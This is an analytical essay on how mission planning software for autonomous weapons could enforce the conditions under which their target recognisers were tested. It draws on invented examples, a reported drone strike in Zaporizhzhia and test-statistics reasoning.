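# Mission planning software as an enforcer of tested operating conditions for autonomous weapons

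## Autonomous weapons, mission planning and tested conditions

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People still decide much of what it does beforehand, using mission planning software to set its route, its targets, and where and when it may attack. In flight, the weapon relies on a recogniser, the onboard software that determines whether something the sensors have detected belongs to a target class, such as tracked vehicles or one type of radar. Testers have tried the recogniser in only some conditions of light, weather and terrain. The planning software already holds the place and time of each mission, so it could in principle compare them with the test conditions and block any mission that the tests do not support.

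No public document describes a fielded mission planning tool that enforces tested operating conditions for a learned recogniser, which is trained on example images instead of programmed with handwritten rules. The idea comes from automated driving and needs some changes before it fits a weapon.

### Weapons that act after launch

There is no generally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the definition above the "standard view" and list the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch among its adherents. In 2026 a UN expert group settled on a similar definition, limited to lethal systems. Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view is too broad, because it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have been in service for decades, and does not require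 artificial intelligence. For some years the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard high enough that the ministry could announce it had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad definition is more useful for questions about planning because it depends on whether anyone has to act after activation.

Under the UN group's earlier draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets in advance. The US directive on autonomy in weapons classifies weapons by how specific the operator's choice of targets is. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific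 target groups that an operator has selected. A missile sent at a tank the operator has selected on a screen fits that definition, but a missile sent to hit any tank it finds in a valley before six in the morning does not.

Much of the argument about such weapons concerns loitering munitions, expendable armed aircraft that search or wait over an area before striking. For the Center for the Study of the Drone, in *Loitering Munitions* (2017), the point of the waiting is that it gives the person at the controls time to decide what to strike. Others use the term for weapons with nobody at the controls. The military analyst Paul Scharre, whom Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* quotes, has in mind weapons that search, decide and attack on their own, with no human able to intervene. Both sorts exist. The Israeli Harpy, the classic early example according to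 Armada International's *Weapons That Watch and Wait* (2024), flies to an area that its crew programmed before launch and then hunts for air-defence radars by itself. Most manufacturers, as a blog post from the ICRC (2023) observed, describe the release of force as staying under a human operator's control, though some also hint that their products could attack without one. (Studies such as *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* call the recogniser's task automatic target recognition.)

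A munition can also lose human supervision in mid-flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes weapons that switch to autonomous operation when they lose contact with the operator, which jamming may cause. So even an army that intends to keep a person supervising its weapons has to plan for them to operate unsupervised.

The plan is especially important when no operator is watching the video feed, because the planning session is then the last chance for anyone to apply judgement to the particular target, place and day. An operator who is watching can recover from a poor plan. If she sees a tractor where the recogniser has reported a tracked vehicle, she can break off the attack. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

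The people who test an autonomous weapon are not present when someone plans a mission. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the decision to put a system into service also typically rests with an authority outside the test organisation. The testers who know where the recogniser fails may never meet the people who launch the weapon, so any information they share has to pass through documents and software.

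### From the test range to the launcher

Suppose an army buys a small loitering munition with a heat camera and software that recognises two classes of target, tracked armoured vehicles and truck-mounted radars. The munition and all the figures that follow are invented.

The test team flies it over a dry inland range from May to September, making 200 passes over tanks and other armoured vehicles with trucks, tractors and excavators parked among them. When the camera looks steeply down, the recogniser finds nine in ten armoured vehicles and rarely mistakes a tractor for one. At shallow angles, less than about 35 degrees below the horizon, it starts to mistake tracked farm machinery for armour. The team tries camouflage nets on only a handful of passes and has no snow to test over.

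The testers record all of this. Their summary gives the nine-in-ten figure, an annex covers the trouble at shallow angles, and the lack of snow appears only in the table of conditions for each flight. The authority that approves weapons for service reads the report and approves this one. An editor then condenses the findings into a sentence in the operator's manual, which accurately warns that performance may degrade at low viewing angles and in conditions not represented in testing.

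Meanwhile, a contractor has been writing the planning software. For each mission, the program requires a launch point, a route, an altitude, and one or more entries from the target-class library, the set of target classes available to load. It also requires a search area and a time window, which set where and when the weapon may look for and attack targets. The program checks whether the battery is sufficient for the distance, then produces a mission file, the data that the crew loads into the weapon.

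In January a planner far to the north must stop armour in a farming valley. Snow covers the ground and the cloud is low, so she sets the munition to search from 250 metres, beneath the cloud, although the testers mostly flew at 1,000. From 1,000 metres, a vehicle 700 metres ahead is about 55 degrees below the horizon. From 250 metres, it is about 20 degrees below, well inside the range where the recogniser confuses tractors with armour. The software has a field for altitude but doesn't calculate the viewing angle. It has the date and coordinates but nothing to compare them with. The battery is sufficient, the mission file looks like any other, and the weapon accepts it.

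The limit reached the manual but not the software, although nobody hid anything or broke a rule. The manual warned of "low viewing angles", but the software needed a number. It could have enforced "at least 35 degrees" if one person had been responsible for entering the figure and another for making the program calculate the angle. The editor had already dropped the figure, so even a careful contractor working from the manual would not have found it. The planner could still have remembered the warning, worked out the angle by hand and changed the plan, but that is a lot to expect on the strength of one sentence in a manual.

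The mission breaks two limits. The tests show that the recogniser does badly at shallow angles, but they did not cover snow, so it may or may not work there. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that the performance of "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect, remains unknown in untested scenarios. The worry about farm machinery is also plausible, since *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists the misidentification of civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain among the ways targeting models can fail.

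### Operating conditions and the validity envelope

Operating conditions are the facts that affect recognition, such as light, weather, terrain, viewing angle and concealment. The validity envelope is the set of operating conditions for which tests support a stated level of recogniser performance. If the invented munition must find nine in ten armoured vehicles with few false alarms, its envelope is roughly dry ground in the warm months, viewing angles of at least 35 degrees, and no nets. The envelope depends on the stated level, so an army content to find seven in ten might have a wider one from the same flights. The radar class would need its own envelope.

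An envelope of this sort is subject to every restriction of the tests behind it. Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence comes from a particular article, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points and by particular measures, and that it supports a claim about the weapon in service only as far as each of these matches reality. They study AI agents that assist command staffs, which are much harder to pin down than a recogniser with two target classes, but even there they think claims about a bounded mission envelope can be defended if the methods mature. If engineers retrain the recogniser, it is no longer the article that was tested, because the old flights tested software that is no longer on board. A weapon that went on learning in the field would have no stable envelope at all, and Lundgren and Wood think it almost certainly could not undergo the testing that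 armies must do before fielding it.

The idea comes from the operational design domain of automated driving. An SAE International standard defines this domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system or feature is specifically designed to function, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, a practical guide for engineers, explains why such limits are needed. Cameras may work poorly when bright sun strikes them at an oblique angle, and cars take longer to brake on ice. A maker who cannot show that the car drives itself safely in such conditions should record them as limits. The maker must then show that the car is safe inside the limits, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to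 the driver.

Writing the limits down is itself difficult. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every possible driving situation, so tests have to target the essential ones. Hawkins adds that no published checklist of conditions can guarantee completeness, and that a very detailed description may become too large to handle. He suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where it turns out to affect the vehicle. The practice is still rare outside the car industry. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the operational design domain to AI systems in general, and notes that auditors of such systems have so far given operational envelopes little priority.

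The concept needs two changes before it fits a weapon. An operational design domain covers what engineers designed a system to do, while a validity envelope covers what tests have shown it to do. A munition designed for winter but never flown in it is inside its design domain over snow and outside its validity envelope. In good practice the two should eventually match, since Hawkins wants the maker to tighten the domain wherever the evidence falls short, but a planner needs to know about the evidence.

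The other change is harder to make because on a battlefield the enemy helps choose the conditions. A car maker can confine its system to motorways, in daylight, in one dry region, and nobody on those roads gains by luring the car out of its domain. An enemy moves at night or in fog, parks under trees, covers his vehicles with nets, burns tyres for smoke and builds decoys. If he learns that the recogniser fails in some condition, he will create more of it. A planner can look up the height of the sun over the search area and get a cloud forecast, but she cannot look up whether the tanks will be under nets. Any check before launch must either rely on an assumption about concealment or leave it out. If the envelope includes "no nets", the enemy has more control over whether that condition is met than the planner does.

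### Silence, warning or refusal

Planning software can treat a mission outside the validity envelope in three ways. One is to produce the mission file without a warning, as it did in the January story. This can mislead, because the same program did check the battery, and a planner who sees that check pass may assume that the mission passed the others too.

With an advisory warning, the software reports that the plan is outside the envelope but lets the planner continue. She would have read that the viewing angle was 20 degrees against a tested minimum of 35, and that no test covered snow. She could then have raised the altitude, chosen another weapon, or dismissed the warning and launched. With a hard refusal, the software will not produce a usable mission file. She would have had to change the plan or find someone with the authority to order an override, which lets a refused plan go ahead.

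The central question is whether the software should warn or refuse, and it has no obvious answer. A warning works only if a busy person reads it and takes it seriously. A refusal doesn't depend on that, but it can be wrong. If snow was forecast and the ground is bare, the software may reject a plan that was within the tested conditions, and the armour in the valley continues towards whoever is in its path. If such false refusals happen often enough, crews will look for ways around the software. Refusals also depend on the software having the right limits, and in the story it never received the 35-degree figure.

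A refusal by the planning software concerns the evidence about the recogniser's performance and does not decide whether an attack is lawful. The law of armed conflict requires, among other things, a judgement of proportionality. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes the attacker as weighing the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects against the anticipated military advantage, which a validity envelope does not measure. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time and has since gone back to carrying civilians. A recogniser operating within its tested conditions could correctly identify it as a bus, and the attack would still hit a protected object.

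The evidence is also relevant to lawyers. The same ICRC paper supports a draft ban on using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, and a commander who uses a recogniser in untested conditions will have trouble showing that he anticipated its effects. But the draft is not yet law (states agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years working out an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported), and a missing test does not by itself make an attack illegal. Designers of planning software would do well to keep test coverage and legality separate on the screen. A program could establish that a mission is "within tested conditions", but if it displayed "approved", a tired planner might take that for a legal opinion.

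## What planners load into an autonomous weapon before launch

Russia and Ukraine both routinely fly drones that attack a target an operator has found and marked, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports. Software then keeps the drone on the target for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The mission file for such an attack can be short because a person is looking at the target, but a drone that must find its own target needs a much fuller file.

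The planner of an autonomous weapon's mission can narrow down the target, time and place of the strike but can't specify them exactly. Armies keep their mission files secret, but manufacturers' descriptions and captured wreckage give a fair idea of what planners enter: target classes and their priority, a search area, a time window, zones where the weapon may not attack, a confidence threshold, and instructions in case the search finds nothing.

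### Target classes and their priority

The planner picks target classes from the target-class library, which the manufacturer and the army's intelligence staff have usually filled beforehand. The contents of each entry depend on the weapon's sensor. The radar-hunting Harpy carries a preloaded library of emitters and compares the signals it receives with the entries. It can attack emitters whose locations were unknown at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, so what it hits depends largely on the library. The Harpy should ignore a radar that the staff leave out, but if they describe an emitter too loosely, it may home in on a friendly or civilian radar with a similar signal. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, it is unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

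A learned recogniser that works from camera images has no comparable list of measurements. Its classes depend on its training images, so retraining can change what a class covers even if its name on the planner's menu stays the same. 24 Kanal's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* reports that Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that makes recognisers for drones, can adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day. This would help an army on the move, but a planner who picks the same class as the day before may then be loading a recogniser that no one has flown over a test range.

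An entry can also include the part of the target to hit. For Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, developers trained the drones' software on images of long-range bombers so that it could recognise the best points to strike. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, people remotely piloted the 117 small quadcopters, and the onboard software took over if the signal lagged or failed. Bombers parked at an air base are an unusually safe target class because little else there looks like them.

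Most target classes can include civilian objects. A planner who selects "vehicle" when she means "tank" authorises attacks on every car in the area. Even a narrow class can be a poor choice if its members are ordinarily civilian. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* recommends limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature", which would allow attacks on tanks but not on fuel storage at a petrol station.

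If the file lists several classes, the weapon also needs a rule for choosing between them. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes software that gives every detected object a weighted score, using criteria that people configure for the mission, and passes the highest scorer to the navigation software. Scaleout doesn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose a munition adds a value for the class (1.0 for a truck-mounted radar, 0.6 for an armoured vehicle) to the recogniser's confidence, a score between 0 and 1. A possible radar with a confidence of 0.5 scores 1.5 and a near-certain armoured vehicle at 0.95 scores 1.55, so the munition attacks the armoured vehicle. If the planner doubles both class values to stress the importance of radars, the totals become 2.5 and 2.15, and the munition attacks the possible radar instead, even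 though it could be a fuel lorry.

### Search area and time window

A commander normally decides where the weapon may search for targets, and the planner draws that area on a map. The weapon flies there, begins searching, and should discard anything it locates outside the area. If the planner swaps two digits of a coordinate, the weapon searches over the wrong village. The damage from drawing too large an area is harder to spot. A planner who draws a six-by-eight-kilometre box around a three-by-four-kilometre valley quadruples the search area, and probably the number of farms in it, without adding any tanks.

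The weapon also needs an accurate position to stay inside the boundary. Jamming can block satellite navigation, so some drones carry pictures of the terrain and match them with images from their cameras. The match may fail if the pictures were taken in summer and the ground is now covered in snow. The weapon could then search outside the planned area even if the planner entered every corner correctly.

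The commander also sets the time window, usually around the movements of friendly troops. An error of an hour, perhaps because someone typed local time into a field meant for universal time, can put those troops underneath the weapon. It can also affect target recognition, because around dawn and dusk a vehicle and the ground behind it may reach nearly the same temperature, which leaves a heat camera with little contrast.

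Even when the clock is right, the planner's information about the area goes out of date during a long window. A lorry travelling at 40 km/h crosses a four-kilometre valley in six minutes, so after half an hour the traffic may be entirely different from that in the last reconnaissance photograph. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* asks states to control both the area and the duration of such searches, arguing that greater range and endurance have made it harder to predict where, when and against whom these weapons use force.

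### No-attack zones

Headquarters commonly keep lists of hospitals, schools, religious buildings and other places that their forces must not strike. A planner can copy the relevant ones into the mission file as no-attack zones, along with the locations of friendly troops. For some anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar signals, planners already mark where the missile may and may not come down. To ignore any target inside a zone, a weapon with a camera has to determine where the target is.

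Scaleout's software estimates this from a single camera. It takes the known size of the object and its apparent size in the image, and calculates:

distance = focal length × real size ÷ size in the image

The real size comes from the class, so if the recogniser gets the class wrong, the distance can be wrong too. If it reports a 4.5-metre tractor 600 metres away as a seven-metre armoured vehicle, software that relied on size alone would put the tractor at about 930 metres. That error could place a tractor in a hospital's car park well outside the hospital's zone. The error shrinks as the weapon closes in, but by then the weapon has already selected the target.

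Ordinary measurement error is easier to deal with than a wrong class, which averaging cannot correct because the same mistake recurs in every frame. Scaleout reports an error of 0.5 to 5 percent for a single frame, or 5 to 50 metres at a kilometre, and says that averaging over many frames brought estimates to within one or two metres of the true position. A sensible planner would add a margin to each zone, large enough to allow for the remaining error, the warhead and a miss.

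Omitting a no-strike zone is worse than drawing one badly. If a hospital moved into a school last week and nobody updated the list of zones, the weapon has no other way to detect the change.

### The confidence threshold

A recogniser gives each detection a confidence score, and the threshold is the lowest score on which the weapon may act. A threshold that is too low leads the weapon to attack the wrong objects, and one that is too high makes it fly past real targets. Engineers would normally choose the threshold from test results. Whether a planner can change it depends on the product, and manufacturers seldom publish its value.

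The right threshold also depends on what is in the search area. In good conditions, at a threshold of 0.5, the invented munition from the January story might correctly report nine in ten armoured vehicles and mistake one tractor in twenty for an armoured vehicle. In a valley with ten armoured vehicles and 40 tractors, it would make nine correct reports and two wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.8, it might report seven in ten armoured vehicles and one tractor in eighty, so only about one report in fifteen would be wrong.

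If all but one of the armoured vehicles drive away before the munition arrives, then at a threshold of 0.5 it can expect 0.9 correct reports and two wrong ones, so about two in three of its reports are of tractors. Even at 0.8, roughly two in five are. This happens although the recogniser works as well as before and the planner has not changed the threshold. A large search area or a long time window can therefore spoil a mission that looked sound when she planned it.

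The score is also easy to misread. A planner can take a confidence of 0.9 to mean that the recogniser is right nine times in ten only if engineers have checked this, and only in the conditions they tested. Over snow, a recogniser trained on summer images may mistake a tractor for a target with a confidence of 0.9. Raising the threshold is therefore a poor substitute for staying inside the validity envelope, though it will tempt a careful planner.

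### When the weapon finds nothing

Some munitions can return and land. For those that can't, the planner or the manufacturer must decide in advance where and when they come down and whether the warhead explodes. Brimstone, a British air-launched anti-armour missile, has a radar seeker that can search for targets by itself. The aircrew can set a search area so that the missile passes over friendly troops before it starts searching, and it can destroy itself if it finds no target there. The Royal Air Force later acquired a version that also has laser guidance, which lets a person mark the target.

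Planners need to specify what the weapon does if its target disappears during an attack. Scaleout's drone flies to where it last detected the vehicle, keeps scanning, and resumes the attack when it detects the target again above a confidence threshold. Scaleout presents this as a strength, and it is one when a tank moves behind a barn. But the drone may instead find a different vehicle of the same class, or something the recogniser mistakes for one, and attack that. It may also follow its target out of the search area unless the boundary still applies during the pursuit.

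A weapon that neither explodes nor returns leaves a live warhead on the ground, where anyone could find it. The enemy may also recover and read its mission file, as Ukraine has done with several Russian files.

### The ALMA demonstration and suppliers' planning tools

In January 2026 a drone searched a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone was part of BAE Systems Bofors' Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, and Scaleout supplied the recogniser. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. People had set the mission's limits beforehand, one of them pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by without intervening. The drone could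 rank only what it had found by the time it stopped searching, so the length of the search also affected which vehicle it hit.

Tom's Hardware stresses that the drone did not need a radio link, and TechRadar adds that the link stayed up throughout the flight. The pilot could have stepped in, so the flight did not test what happens when he can't.

Scaleout's article describes a winter test at Karlskoga at −18 °C, with snow and heavy fog. The drone ran YOLOv8 Nano, a small object-detection network, on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a computer that hobbyists can buy. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate demonstration from the ALMA strike. That is probably right, because the airframe was an Airolit S1 and the listed targets were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, none of them an engineering vehicle. It is safest to attribute the snow to both flights, but the temperature,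 the fog and YOLOv8 Nano only to the one Scaleout describes.

Scaleout reports a processing delay of about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 60 centimetres. It concedes that the fog "challenged our object detection models" but does not say how often they missed or misidentified vehicles. A planner would need that information more than the delay. Scaleout also says that a recogniser's performance depends on the conditions it was trained in, and that Arctic surroundings, camouflage or new kinds of target will degrade it. Its remedy is to retrain the model and send the new version to the drones.

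Suppliers describe the planning only in outline. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says that the company's software chooses targets using "mission requirements" and data gathered in flight. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports a claim by Auterion, which makes drone software, that one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised the strikes, after which the drones flew to three different targets and hit them. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes permission to operate "within a clearly defined boundary" and compares it to the trust placed in a human drone operator who does not make mission-level decisions.

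Scout AI, an American start-up, has moved furthest away from fill-in forms. TechSpot reports that in the company's demonstration, someone entered a command phrase, and an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone destroyed a target with explosives. A person who types a phrase may never draw a search area or choose a threshold. Software can check a boundary on a map, but something must first turn the phrase into a boundary, and the planner would need to see it to say whether it matched what she meant.

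### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had no radio link to their operators. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded against the wall, near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on 24 August. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

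Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones around the city since May. Shortly before the attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, that had hit a Ukrainian site. The drone had no control antenna and carried only a camera and a computer. He had seen that arrangement on only one other Russian drone, the V2U, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. On 3 July, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas had come into wide use there.

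The physical evidence is fairly strong. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. The computers were not encrypted, and officials say this let specialists read the terrain images that kept the drones on course and the code that listed what their makers had trained them to recognise and attack. Outsiders have only the officials' account of what the code contains.

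Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that neither of the two drones the reporters saw was the one that killed the three people. That drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article, though officials say they examined its computer too.

Investigators infer that the operators programmed a flight to the petrol station and that the software picked the final target on arrival, most likely the propane tanks. The missing antenna does not establish this, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The Nvidia computer doesn't establish it either, because a drone could use the same computer just to match terrain, although Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie* quotes Bondar as calling it the "best evidence" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. The list of target categories is much better evidence, but it shows only what the drone could have attacked. The drone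 hit a wall on the way in, so it is unclear what it had selected, or whether it had selected anything yet.

Interia also quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who called the drone a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. If he is right, its recogniser learned from simulated scenes. No public evidence indicates how well the recogniser performed on real ones.

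The target class in the mission file was probably propane tanks, and the operators chose the area around a petrol station in an inhabited city. The confidence threshold, the time window and any no-attack zones are not public. Flight time limits the time window, and an ordinary Molniya can stay in the air for about 40 minutes, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*. The investigators got their evidence from some of the drones, which failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

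A validity envelope might not have prevented these deaths. The drone hit the building because it flew too low, and its recogniser may have been working as intended, with a clear view of a familiar type of tank. A planning tool that compared only light, weather and viewing angle with test conditions could have approved the mission. To prevent the deaths, the software would have had to check the height of the approach against the buildings below, or rule out the target class or the neighbourhood altogether. The people who sent a drone to a city petrol station presumably would not have asked it to rule out either.

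Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defences now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software. The sheeting changes the conditions for recognition and, like camouflage nets, is something a planner cannot look up before launch.

### Public evidence for six weapons

The V2U, the drone in which Beskrestnov first saw the camera-and-computer arrangement, is the least documented case. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that it is probably fully autonomous, because Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control but enough computing power for recognition, and saw it apparently choose targets independently. The table covers only what planners or developers appear to have set. It omits confidence thresholds because none of the six has a published value.

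| Weapon | Target class | Area | Time | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar emitters in a preloaded library; entries not public | An area the crew programs before launch; permitted size not public | Window not public | TechRadar describes autonomous attack; *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* calls its use in that mode unclear |
| Brimstone | Armoured vehicles; recognition criteria not public | A search area set before launch; combat settings not public | Not public | General descriptions of the missile, including self-destruction when it finds no target |
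| ALMA demonstrator | Several objects, with an armoured engineering vehicle ranked highest; priority values not public | Part of a Swedish test range; boundary not public | About 200 seconds of search, under 320 in all; permitted window not public | Tom's Hardware and TechRadar on a supplier's demonstration |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia | Probably propane tanks; full list not public | Around a petrol station; boundary not public | Window not public; ordinary Molniyas fly for about 40 minutes | Wreckage and officials' statements, as Meduza and the Hindustan Times relay them |
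| V2U | Not public | Not public | Not public | CSIS on Ukrainian technical analysis and behaviour in combat |
| Operation Spiderweb quadcopters | Long-range bombers, with points to strike | Russian air bases; software boundary not public | Not public | Scientific American; people piloted the drones unless the link failed |

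## Turning test results into limits that software can check

To enforce the limits of the tests, planning software needs a rule that gives a yes or no for a given altitude, date and place. The army must first choose the level of performance it wants and how sure it wants to be of getting it. Most of the difficulty comes from another decision that someone must make, which is what to assume about conditions between those tested in flight.

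### Ranges, tables and fitted models

The simplest envelope gives a range for each operating condition, like the rough one for the fictional munition in the January story. A planner can read the list in seconds, and a program needs only one check per line. *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) takes this approach for drones and land vehicles. It defines how far each condition can vary, from rain and light to landscape, and grades environments from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging). The grades are convenient, but a recogniser may have trouble with different conditions than people do. For example, a moonless night, which a pilot would grade badly, hardly affects a heat camera.

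A set of ranges allows every value within each range and every combination of those values. Suppose the testers flew at 35 to 50 degrees only around noon, and made all their dawn flights at steeper angles. The ranges would still allow a dawn attack at 35 degrees, which nobody has tested. Performance can also drop in the middle of a single range. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images of vehicles taken at 15 and 60 degrees below the horizon. It was right about 73 percent of the time at those two angles, but only 57 to 58 percent of the time at 30 and 45 degrees. A tester who had tried only 15 and 60 degrees would have recorded the higher figure for the whole range.

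A table of tested combinations is more cautious. Each row lists one combination, such as dry ground with no nets, at noon, from 35 to 50 degrees, and the number of passes and errors. The software approves a plan only if it fits a row with good enough results. This assumes nothing about combinations without a row, but it treats everything within a row as alike, so 36 degrees counts the same as 49. Narrower ranges make this safer, but each extra row needs its own test flights.

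A table can also distinguish conditions where the system performed badly from conditions nobody tested. The 20-degree viewing angle in January would match a row with bad results, while the snow would match no row at all. Ranges would put both outside the envelope without recording why. The difference matters to a planner with a few weeks to spare, because she could ask the testers to fly over snow, but more test flights would not make the same recogniser good at 20 degrees.

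The remaining option is a fitted model. A statistician fits a curve to all the flights together, and the software uses the curve to predict the error rate under the planned conditions. For the invented munition, the chance of mistaking a tractor for an armoured vehicle might follow this formula, with the angle in degrees:

chance of a mistake = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.1 × angle − 0.56))

That gives error rates of 0.7 percent at 55 degrees, 5 percent at 35 and 19 percent at 20. These are best estimates, so the model should also supply a confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. The gap between the estimate and the bound is wider where the testers flew less. If the army will accept mistakes on 5 percent of tractors, any angle steeper than 35 degrees is acceptable according to the estimate, but the bound might not drop to 5 percent until 41. The software should then enforce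 a minimum of 41 degrees, which the army can bring closer to 35 by flying more tests.

A fitted model gets the most out of a small number of flights, because each flight also informs the predictions for similar conditions. But the statistician has to assume that performance changes smoothly and in a way the formula can express. The formula above cannot describe a recogniser that works at 40 and 60 degrees and fails at 50. It will also produce an answer for conditions far from any test. For example, if a programmer codes dry ground as 0, wet ground as 1 and snow as 2, a model fitted only to dry and wet ground will still give a percentage for snow. The confidence bound does not protect against these errors, because its calculation assumes that the curve has the right shape.

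So a model also needs a check that the testers flew in conditions close to the planned ones, which again requires the ranges or the table. An army could reasonably start with a table and use a fitted model only to fill in between neighbouring rows.

### How many trials an envelope needs

A recogniser that makes no errors in a test may still make them in service. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

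upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the testers made only five passes over netted vehicles and the recogniser found the vehicle every time, the upper bound on its miss rate is 45 percent. A recogniser that missed netted vehicles that often would still find the vehicle on all five passes one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that an error rate is below 5 percent takes 59 trials without an error, or 93 if one error occurs.

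Light, weather, ground, viewing angle and concealment, at three levels each, make 3^5 = 243 combinations. Testing each combination separately to the 5 percent standard takes 59 trials per combination, or 243 × 59 = 14,337 in total, even if the recogniser never makes a mistake.

| Error rate shown to be below | Error-free trials for one combination | Trials for all 243 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 7,047 |
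| 5 percent | 59 | 14,337 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 72,657 |

The Department of Defense's guidebook lists many more than five conditions. It names ten for the weather alone, including humidity, wind and sun angle, and also lists terrain, clutter and the enemy's actions. It puts the expected number of possible combinations of conditions and scenarios in the billions or trillions. Nineteen conditions with three levels each would produce more than a billion combinations.

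The team in the invented example made 200 passes. If 120 of them were at steep angles and the recogniser found the armour on 108, that is the nine in ten reported in the summary, but the 95 percent lower confidence bound is only about 84 percent. An army that wants to be 95 percent sure of finding at least nine in ten can't get that assurance from these results under any conditions, even over dry ground in July.

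The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten passes over the same parked tank on one afternoon provide much less evidence than ten passes over ten tanks in ten places. Shaya warns of the same problem in image collections, where pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, so a random split puts close copies in both the training set and the test set. One of the official splits used in that paper is itself random, so the network's 91 percent score on it probably overstates its performance.

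Luck also matters when there are so many combinations. A recogniser with a true error rate of 1 percent, which is far better than the standard, has a 45 percent chance of making at least one error in 59 trials. If the testers allowed no errors, it would fail in about 109 of the 243 combinations, and the software would later block missions in those combinations even though the recogniser met the standard. A recogniser with an error rate of exactly 5 percent in every combination would pass in about 12. Testers can reduce the effect of luck by flying even more trials and allowing a few errors.

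### Cutting the number of flights

Flying 14,337 passes for one small munition is impractical. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends designed experiments, in which statisticians choose a few combinations that reveal as much as possible. A standard design covers five conditions, each at three levels, with 18 combinations. Each level of each condition appears in six of them, and each pair of levels from two different conditions appears in two.

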